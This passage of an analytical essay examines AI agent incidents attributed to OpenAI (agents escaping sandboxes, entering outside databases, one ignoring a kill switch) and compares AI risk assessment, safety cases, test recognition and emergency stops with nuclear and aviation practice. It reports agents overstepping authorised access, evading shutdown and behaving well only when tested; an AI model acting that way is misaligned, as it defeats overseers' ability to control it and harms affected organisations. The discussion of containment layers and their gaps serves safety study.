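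The escape on 20 September came 25 days after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat, which is the clearest evidence that the first corrections were not enough. But the company reacted much faster than it had in the summer, stopping the affected run and pausing other work within five days. California alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

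A few days into the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company found the fault before release and gave up sales because of it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. The July incident had involved the same sort of fault in an older model. According to the Russian edition of *Inc.* (2026), there were also reports by November that the next version was delayed, although OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the incidents.

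Older incidents also kept coming to light. In September, OpenAI published six under a new reporting framework (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month, it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, in Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). In October, it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

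California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint states that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Infobae reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of those cases public. The complaint also describes access to a foreign government's health databases. This is probably the break-in at Australia's health ministry that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026) mentions. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

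A rising count does not prove that AI systems are behaving worse. Companies find old incidents when they search old records, just as airlines receive more reports when they make reporting easier. The two "critical" cases are more troubling, because better reporting cannot explain the delay. Somebody should have noticed when an agent entered a medical or financial database.

### Hinton's prediction

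Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expects worse incidents than those so far. He told The Guardian in an interview published on 3 November that an AI "Chernobyl" would come later in 2026 or in 2027. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* explains that he meant an event on that scale, not a nuclear accident. His examples were a cyberattack on the power supply and an outage that stopped the financial system for a week.

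He compared the summer's incidents to Three Mile Island, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather Of AI' Accuses Altman, Musk And Zuckerberg Of Ignoring Risks*. The comparison is good in some ways, since neither killed anyone and both times the people in charge misread their instruments. But nuclear accidents did not steadily worsen until one was a catastrophe. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants and share lessons, and the country has had no worse reactor accident since. Soviet engineers had known about the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods since tests in 1983, but had not corrected it when it helped destroy the reactor three years later.

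Hinton's prediction is easier to check than most because he gave a deadline. He was vaguer about the size of the event, since a regional power cut and a national one might both count. Others expect something similar. According to UNIAN, Axios reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for a first AI disaster, which specialists expected within 6 to 12 months.

He also thinks that society could recover from such an event, and that it might finally make leaders pay attention. A year earlier, he had said that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment", according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). Such a disaster would therefore be a warning that did great harm. It would still be far short of civilisational-scale harm, and would give little evidence of whether people could still learn from an even worse accident.

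### What a record of learning would look like

OpenAI has promised a rule that directly addresses the decision of 27 June. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The company also says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule seems more important than the monitoring, because staff in June had an alarm two weeks before the attack and decided to let the run continue. Runs that OpenAI had paused for alarms that turned out to be false would be evidence that the rule was working. If nobody ever paused a run unnecessarily, staff would probably still be giving agents the benefit of the doubt.

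Outsiders also need to know whether a company has found the real cause. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators establish which training produced the behaviour, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the planned remedies would work. The August investigation was much narrower. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at one week of activity, and had to leave out the company's safeguards and remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

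In November OpenAI began giving METR, Apollo Research and two other groups wider access, including to unfinished models and training data. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material. That is an improvement on six days, but OpenAI still has more control over what is examined than an air accident investigator would accept from an airline.

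If the industry is learning, developers should increasingly find incidents before the victims do, and the time between the first warning sign and stopping the run should fall from weeks to hours. Causes identified at one company should also stop leading to incidents at others, which requires companies to share reports as airlines do. The industry would be failing to learn if agents kept escaping in the same way after a company had announced a fix, if the harm grew from one incident to the next, or if the public kept finding out about serious cases from lawsuits. Based on the evidence up to November, response times have improved, but late discovery and repeated escapes continue.

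A year without incidents would be hard to interpret, because agents that had stopped misbehaving and agents that had learned to hide it would look the same. Companies could test their monitoring by letting outside researchers run a few agents with instructions to break the rules in harmless ways, without telling the monitoring staff. A fall in reported incidents would be good news if staff caught nearly all of these agents within hours, but it would mean little if they missed many.

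## Can the risk be measured as engineering risks are?

Many people who think advanced AI is a different kind of hazard put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a sound basis for such figures and that governments should not act on them. Accident researchers disagree about probability estimates even for ordinary machines. Perrow and Leveson distrust them, while nuclear engineers have calculated the chances of accidents for half a century.

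### A small fault tree

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the events that lead to it. Engineers use it for accidents that happen too rarely to estimate their chance from past cases. They often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes.

Suppose a nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its reactor. It takes power from the grid and keeps two diesel generators in reserve. The grid fails once in 20 years, and each generator fails to start one time in 50 (these figures are invented). The plant loses all power if the grid and both generators fail together, so if the failures are independent, engineers multiply the chances:

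0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years

A flood could also disable the grid connection and both generators at once. If a flood that bad comes once in 10,000 years, the plant now has two ways to lose power, and engineers add their chances:

0.00002 + 0.0001 = 0.00012 a year, or about once in 8,300 years

The flood accounts for five-sixths of the total. A third generator in the same basement would therefore be nearly useless, while moving one generator uphill would help a lot. Analysts who forgot about floods would get only a sixth of the correct total, and checking their arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

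### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first assessment of this kind for whole nuclear plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and at worst about once in 3,000. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

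That March, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some insulation. The fire burned through cables and disabled many safety systems at once. Rasmussen's team had given little attention to this kind of accident. In 1978 a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The committee could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

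The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had listed small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers, and both contributed to the accident. Its list of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk. In 1988 the commission asked the companies running American nuclear plants to look for weak points in each plant, and most found something to improve.

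The total is still hard to check. Five large power reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times Rasmussen's central estimate. But his team studied two American designs, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima by flooding the backup power. The United States has had one meltdown in about 4,500 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate were right, the chance of at least one meltdown there by now would be about 20 per cent, so the American record is consistent both with a correct estimate and with one that is several times too low.

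Nuclear engineers also had records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records of how often an AI agent deceives its monitor.

### How many tests would be enough

Engineers can sometimes estimate risk without a fault tree by running the system many times. If the system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

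Testing alone cannot feasibly show that a failure rate is very small. Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure of any particular kind in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

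Aviation engineers solve this problem partly with physics. They know how metal bends and weakens under repeated stress, so they can load a wing to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service and infer how it will behave in milder conditions. They also use redundancy. If each of two engines fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. The manufacturer can demonstrate the single-engine rate with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 engines could complete in about four months.

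Airlines then build up a safety record in service, but that record applies only while the design stays the same. Boeing's 737 had been flying for half a century when the company introduced the Max, with new software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two Max aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Aviation regulators require developers of the most critical software to show that every requirement leads to code, that all the code serves a requirement, and that their tests have exercised it. They do not ask for a failure rate for the software itself. Nobody can meet these requirements for an AI model, because its developers cannot match individual weights to requirements. They also have no theory that predicts from the weights what the model will do in a new situation, as physics predicts how a wing will behave. A backup adds little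 protection if it is a copy of the model with the same flaws.

The most promising way to measure AI risk is to count failures in use. If people use a model 100 million times a day, it will reach three billion uses in about a month, and if there were no failures, its developer could claim a failure rate below one in a billion. A rate of one in a billion would still mean a failure about every ten days. But somebody would have to recognise every failure, and developers replace their models every few months. Everyday use also provides little evidence of what a model would do with a rare opportunity to escape human control.

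### When a system can recognise a test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and turn up the pollution controls. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. They would have passed any number of laboratory tests, and researchers found the problem only by measuring emissions while driving.

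Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 of every 100 real opportunities, but recognises 99 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then misbehave in only 1 test in 10,000, and would have about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If it did, the rule would put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100. If the model recognised every test, it would never fail one, and further testing would only make people more confident in an estimate that was too low.

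OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers can also measure behaviour in ordinary use, as the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars did. This should catch faults that show up every day, but it cannot catch in time a fault that appears only when a system has a real chance of taking control.

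### Risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, tries to adapt the nuclear engineers' method to AI systems. Nobody can list every hazard of a general-purpose model, so assessors sample the whole range of possible hazards by considering different aspects of the system in turn. They then model the pathways between hazards and harms in both directions. For the hospital agent that orders medicines, they might start with its ability to place orders and ask what harm could follow, then start with a poisoned patient and ask what could have caused it. A workbook guides them through the process and requires them to record their reasoning and uncertainty.

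The result so far is a procedure that makes omissions less likely and disagreements easier to locate. For many steps on a pathway, though, assessors have no failure records and must rely on judgement, so two careful teams could reach very different estimates of the total risk. Rasmussen's team understated the uncertainty in its estimates even though it had much better data.

### Safety cases

Safety cases require developers to argue that their systems are safe. They come from older safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Britain, for example, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case can combine test results, calculations and evidence about staff and procedures, so it does not have to end in a single probability.

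A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who compiled the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

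OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Its guidelines did not cover the use of models after training.

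Some of the rules could help to prevent another Nimrod. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that someone from another team has to look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk independently and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can then each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time, and auditors get enough access to check the argument. If somebody discovers a flaw that undermines the argument, the company has to be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

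The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but wrote that meeting all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, a weakness that fault trees share. He would count an agent's attempt to do harm as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. Counting attempts also seems statistically useful, since they are more common than successes and so provide more data.

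By November OpenAI had started to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts can reveal weaknesses, but a failed attempt is good evidence of containment only if the models tried their hardest. Cutting off the internet is more convincing because it removes a branch of the fault tree without requiring an estimate of its probability.

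### Risk thresholds

American nuclear regulators compare a plant's estimated risk with a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. AI companies have mostly set thresholds for capability instead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for models that could make existing routes to severe harm worse and a "Critical" threshold for models that could open new ones. Models that reach either threshold need stronger safeguards, but neither threshold specifies how likely harm is.

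OpenAI tracks a capability under this framework only if the risk meets five criteria, including that it is measurable. In the 2025 version, biological, chemical and cyber capabilities qualified, as did AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberately doing badly in tests did not yet meet all the criteria, so OpenAI put them in a separate research category. The abilities in that category matter most for a loss of control. The choice is defensible, since a threshold that nobody can measure is not much use, but it means the formal limits cover the best-understood dangers.

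Thresholds have at least led companies to publish some commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with safety policies, all meant to keep risk at an acceptable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' policies and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted all its competitors' best practices would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median score.

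A more ambitious proposal from OpenAI, reported on 1 December 2026, would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed level. They would define the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next fragment of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely fragments, so a lower figure is better.

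Perplexity is precise, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Perplexity also measures capability, not danger, so regulators would still need to learn how the two are related.

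### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the latest survey, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. On the general question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

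The median had been 5 per cent in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives that year's question, which asked about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline and includes outcomes in which everybody survives. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion could move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

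Only about 10 per cent of the nearly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underrate the survey's reliability because they misunderstand its methods. A bigger problem is that the answers depend heavily on the wording. The same researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. In the previous survey the gap was 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If people's dates shift by half a century when the question is reworded, their estimates of something as unfamiliar as extinction are unlikely to be more stable.

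The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a more careful method. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) debated for months and revised their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as nearly 3 per cent. That was the AI specialists' median; the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In a smaller study two years later, the institute brought together people chosen for their opposing views. After eight weeks, one side put the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent.

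People who work on AI safety often give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent within a decade (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates, including one of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Palisade interviewed Irving and eleven other current and former employees of AI companies, and admits that they are not a representative sample (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

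*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and one severe hurricane can cost that much.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
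|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the 2024 survey | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | No deadline | Mean 50.5% |
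| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | No deadline | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Panel of 272 experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost, for example | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

These figures are answers to different questions, though people sometimes quote them together. Even the two groups in the tournament, who answered the same question, gave estimates that differed by a factor of eight.

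### Whether such figures have a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their objection in a 2024 essay. Insurers estimate the probability of a car accident by counting similar cases, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours. Astronomers calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from a theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Forecasters are left to rely on judgement, and their records can show whether to trust it only on questions that resolve often enough to score.

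It takes a very long time to judge how accurate forecasts of rare events are. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely events a 1 per cent chance, another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance, and none of the events happens. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37 per cent chance of this result, and the second's imply a 90 per cent chance. The evidence favours the lower estimates by only about 2.5 to 1, although the two sets of estimates differ by a factor of ten.

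Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on questions about AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figure for extinction, but the specialists did not do much better.

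People who defend the estimates can reply that governments have to decide something, and that if they do nothing, they are also assuming the risk is small. Nuclear engineers rely on experts' judgement too, for example about rare earthquakes. Even the lowest estimates would be alarming in any other industry. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is what Rasmussen's team estimated for the melting of a single reactor core.

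Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers are imprecise. A government that required safeguards at 10 per cent but not at 5 would be relying on a difference that may only reflect how people round. But a lack of evidence for a high figure doesn't show that the risk is low, and the reply is persuasive to that extent. Jackson avoids the problem by comparing scenarios that range from extreme abundance to catastrophe, without asking how likely each one is. His preferred policy, resilience, does some good in all of them, though it would do the least in a disaster with no survivors.

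### Ruin and precaution

A precautionary argument tries to justify restrictions without a precise probability. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, argued with several colleagues in 2014 that ruin differs from ordinary loss because no one can recover from it. If an activity has a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, civilisation has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, however large the benefits in the good years. They concluded that when the worst outcome is global ruin, the people who want to take the risk should have to prove that it is safe. For AI, this would put the burden of proof on developers rather than their critics.

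The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids too much, because nearly every new technology could conceivably lead to disaster, and so could rejecting it. A ban on advanced AI might leave people without a treatment that would have stopped a pandemic, so the principle could forbid both building AI and refusing to build it. Taleb and his colleagues used their version of the principle to argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops. Farmers have grown these crops on a large scale since 1996 without anything like ruin. Defenders of the limits could answer that thirty years is too short to tell, but it is unclear what record would satisfy them.

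In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that precaution tends to escalate. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, though the version that passed was narrower. Governments had to build the system for controlling nuclear weapons only once, but AI will not be the last powerful digital technology, and each new one could bring further restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask people who want extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

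The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposed a narrower principle that avoids much of Sunstein's objection. He would plan for the worst case only if the threat is realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would give up relatively little by taking precautions. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists showed that this threat was not realistic by pointing out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. There is no similar natural experiment to show whether a threat from AI is realistic.

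Advanced AI clearly meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities. People disagree most about whether the threat is realistic and how much they would give up by guarding against it. Yudkowsky and Soares would gladly give up superintelligence, since they expect it to kill everyone before anyone could enjoy the benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor think the losses from heavy restrictions are fairly certain and the catastrophe is speculative. Someone who accepts the precautionary argument in principle could therefore still take either side on restricting AI.

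### What would settle the question

People can check estimates of the steps that would lead to human extinction, even though they can't check an estimate of extinction itself by waiting to see whether it happens. Since 1979, American nuclear regulators have studied minor incidents at power plants and estimated how close each came to damaging a reactor core. AI developers could publish similar forecasts before each major training run. A company might estimate a 1 in 100 chance that an agent escapes its sandbox, a 1 in 10 chance that monitors miss an escape, and a 1 in 10 chance that staff respond too slowly to an alarm. Outsiders could then compare each figure with what happened and look for any single weakness that made several safeguards fail together.

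If such forecasts stayed accurate through several generations of models, including some large jumps in capability, engineers could use them to estimate many AI risks, and safety cases could include those estimates. If the error rates changed unpredictably with each new model, regulators would have to rely on rules that don't require probability estimates, such as requiring dangerous training to be done on computers disconnected from the internet. Researchers could also compare how often models misbehave in tests and in ordinary use. If the rates were close, test results would be more trustworthy for common faults, but not for estimating the risk of a takeover.

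## Emergency stops in engineering practice and in law

Some safety rules, such as the familiar requirement that a dangerous machine have an emergency stop, need no estimate of probability. Narayanan and Kapoor count circuit breakers and fail-safes among the ordinary controls on AI, but they are wary of giving governments emergency powers. People who think advanced AI is a different kind of hazard doubt that a stop would work against a system that had planned for it. Accident researchers ask what condition a stop would leave everything in and who has the authority to use it.

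### How engineers stop a machine

The international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once and lets them run down.
- Category 1 uses the machine's own power to bring it to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

Another standard, ISO 13850, permits only categories 0 and 1 in an emergency, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. A fan can safely coast to a stop, but a heavy saw blade might spin for minutes without power, so it is safer to brake it with the motor before cutting the power. The braking could fail, so engineers often add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds whether or not the blade has stopped.

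The hospital agent that orders medicines could have the same three kinds of stop. Staff could end its program at once, let it finish or cancel its open orders first, or pause it while it kept its access to the ordering system. Letting the agent handle its open orders is sensible if it has made an innocent mistake, but if staff suspect it of deceiving them, a separate and much simpler program should cancel the orders.

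An emergency stop also has to work when the machine's controls do not. ISO 13850 requires that the stop override every other function and that releasing the button not restart the machine. On many machines, pressing the red button forces electrical contacts apart, which cuts the power without involving the computer that runs the machine. An AI company that followed the same principle would run its stop on computers its agents could not reach or change. OpenAI's agents took control of a shared internal service in July, and a stop that depended on that service might have failed when staff needed it.

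People seldom use an emergency stop, so it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose it fails once in 50 years on average. If staff test it every year, the last test was on average six months ago, and the chance that the stop is broken when someone needs it is about

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

Monthly tests would reduce this to about 1 in 1,200. Software doesn't wear out, but a stop for an AI system could easily break when someone changes the programs around it. The system's owner should therefore test the stop after every significant change as well as on a schedule.

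### When off is not safe

When operators shut down a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction stops within seconds, but the radioactive material left behind keeps giving off heat. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power and falls to about half a per cent after a day. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour. The three reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted because the tsunami then disabled the power for their cooling.

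Pilots can shut down a burning engine and land using the other one, because engineers designed the aircraft to fly on a single engine. Switching off faulty automation is harder if the crew cannot take over its work. In March 2019 the software on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max kept pushing the nose down. The crew used the cutout switches, which stopped the software but also disabled the electric motor that would have helped them raise the nose. They could not turn the wheel that does the motor's job by hand because the aircraft was flying too fast. They appear to have switched the motor back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

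An AI system that helped run a power grid could present either problem. Its safe state might be one in which an older program or trained control-room staff had control, and the operators would need to know beforehand that the replacement could take over its work.

### Stopping an AI agent layer by layer

The table lists what an agent depends on and people can take away, from the agent's own program down to the hardware.

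| Layer | What people do | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process | End the program | Further steps by that agent | Orders already sent, other agents, and anything that restarts the program |
| Credentials | Cancel its passwords and keys | Use of the accounts they open | The agent keeps running and may have other ways in |
| Network access | Block its connections | Contact with suppliers, other agents and the internet | Work inside its own environment, and copies already outside |
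| Inference servers | Cut its link to the model, or stop the model | Every decision that needs that model | Copies of the model elsewhere, and simple programs the agent left running |
| Chips | Stop sending a permission signal | All computing on those chips | Chips without the feature, and stored weights |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, published interim advice about agents on 20 August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its central requirement, that people should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that staff may also have to restrict its network access and break its connection to the inference service, the computers that run the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges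 Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises keeping the agent's program separate from the inference service where possible. A hospital that did this could cut off one agent without stopping the model for everybody else.

The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. If the hospital agent used a pharmacist's password, cancelling the password would lock out the pharmacist as well. The NCSC also favours credentials that expire quickly. If an agent's access lapses every 15 minutes unless the hospital renews it, the hospital can cut the agent off by not renewing, even if nobody can find where the agent is running. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that such credentials ensure that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

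Turner describes four levels of network access for an agent, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the agent uses a model on the organisation's own computers. This last level contains the agent best, but an outside provider can no longer stop the agent by cutting off the model. The organisation would need its own reliable way to stop the agent.

The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent they are dealing with, for example from its network address. This matters for shutdown because the victim of an attack may notice it first. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in July but did not know to ask OpenAI to stop it.

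The advice is voluntary, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. The current advice relies on several layers because any one of them can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* mentions an OpenAI agent that staff eventually had to stop by hand after it failed to respond to a kill switch.

#### Chips that need permission

Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from "the authorities" each minute and stop working if none arrived. Trains have long had a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. The advantage is that the machine stops if the connection breaks, whereas an ordinary stop command works only if it reaches the machine.

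The disadvantage is that a fault in the signal might stop every chip that relied on it at once. A signal available 99.99 per cent of the time would still be missing for about 53 minutes a year. A permit that lasted a day would prevent most of these accidental shutdowns, but a rogue AI could then run for up to a day after the authorities had withdrawn permission. The chip would also need a way to distinguish the dangerous model from other work. Otherwise the authorities could not stop the model without also stopping hospital records and bank payments on the same machines.

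Control of the signal would also be politically valuable. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey already worry that Britain could lose access to American AI through a "foreign kill switch". They recommend running advanced models locally and negotiating guarantees between governments. Countries with the same worry would be reluctant to buy chips that needed permission from Washington, and might buy or make ones that did not. A chip-level stop is in principle the most powerful of the five, but it is therefore probably the furthest from being ready.

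### Whether "switch" is the wrong word

Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that the metaphor itself is the problem, because it treats many connected technologies as a single device. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He thinks these actions have no chance of working unless a company has decided in advance how it will respond.

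Technology executives have had a similar argument. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, publicly supports kill switches under human control, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates says a switch is "not enough" and wants continuous automatic monitoring.

Baker and Kahana are right about the metaphor, since no layer in the table covers everything. But partial measures can prevent a lot of harm. Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could have been enough for the incidents so far. Cutting off the inference servers would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were using OpenAI's own models. Gates's monitoring is also compatible with a switch, just as a machine can have both guards and an emergency stop.

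The word could still do harm if it made people overconfident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Ted Lieu's office, quotes Mark Beall, who runs a group that supports kill-switch legislation, as saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He means that companies with good controls will sell more AI for more important work. That may be true, but this wider use would offset some of the safety gained from the controls, and would more than offset it if the controls were worse than the companies thought.

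### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Californian Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texan Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to make rules within 90 days of its becoming law. Companies it covers would have to be able to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
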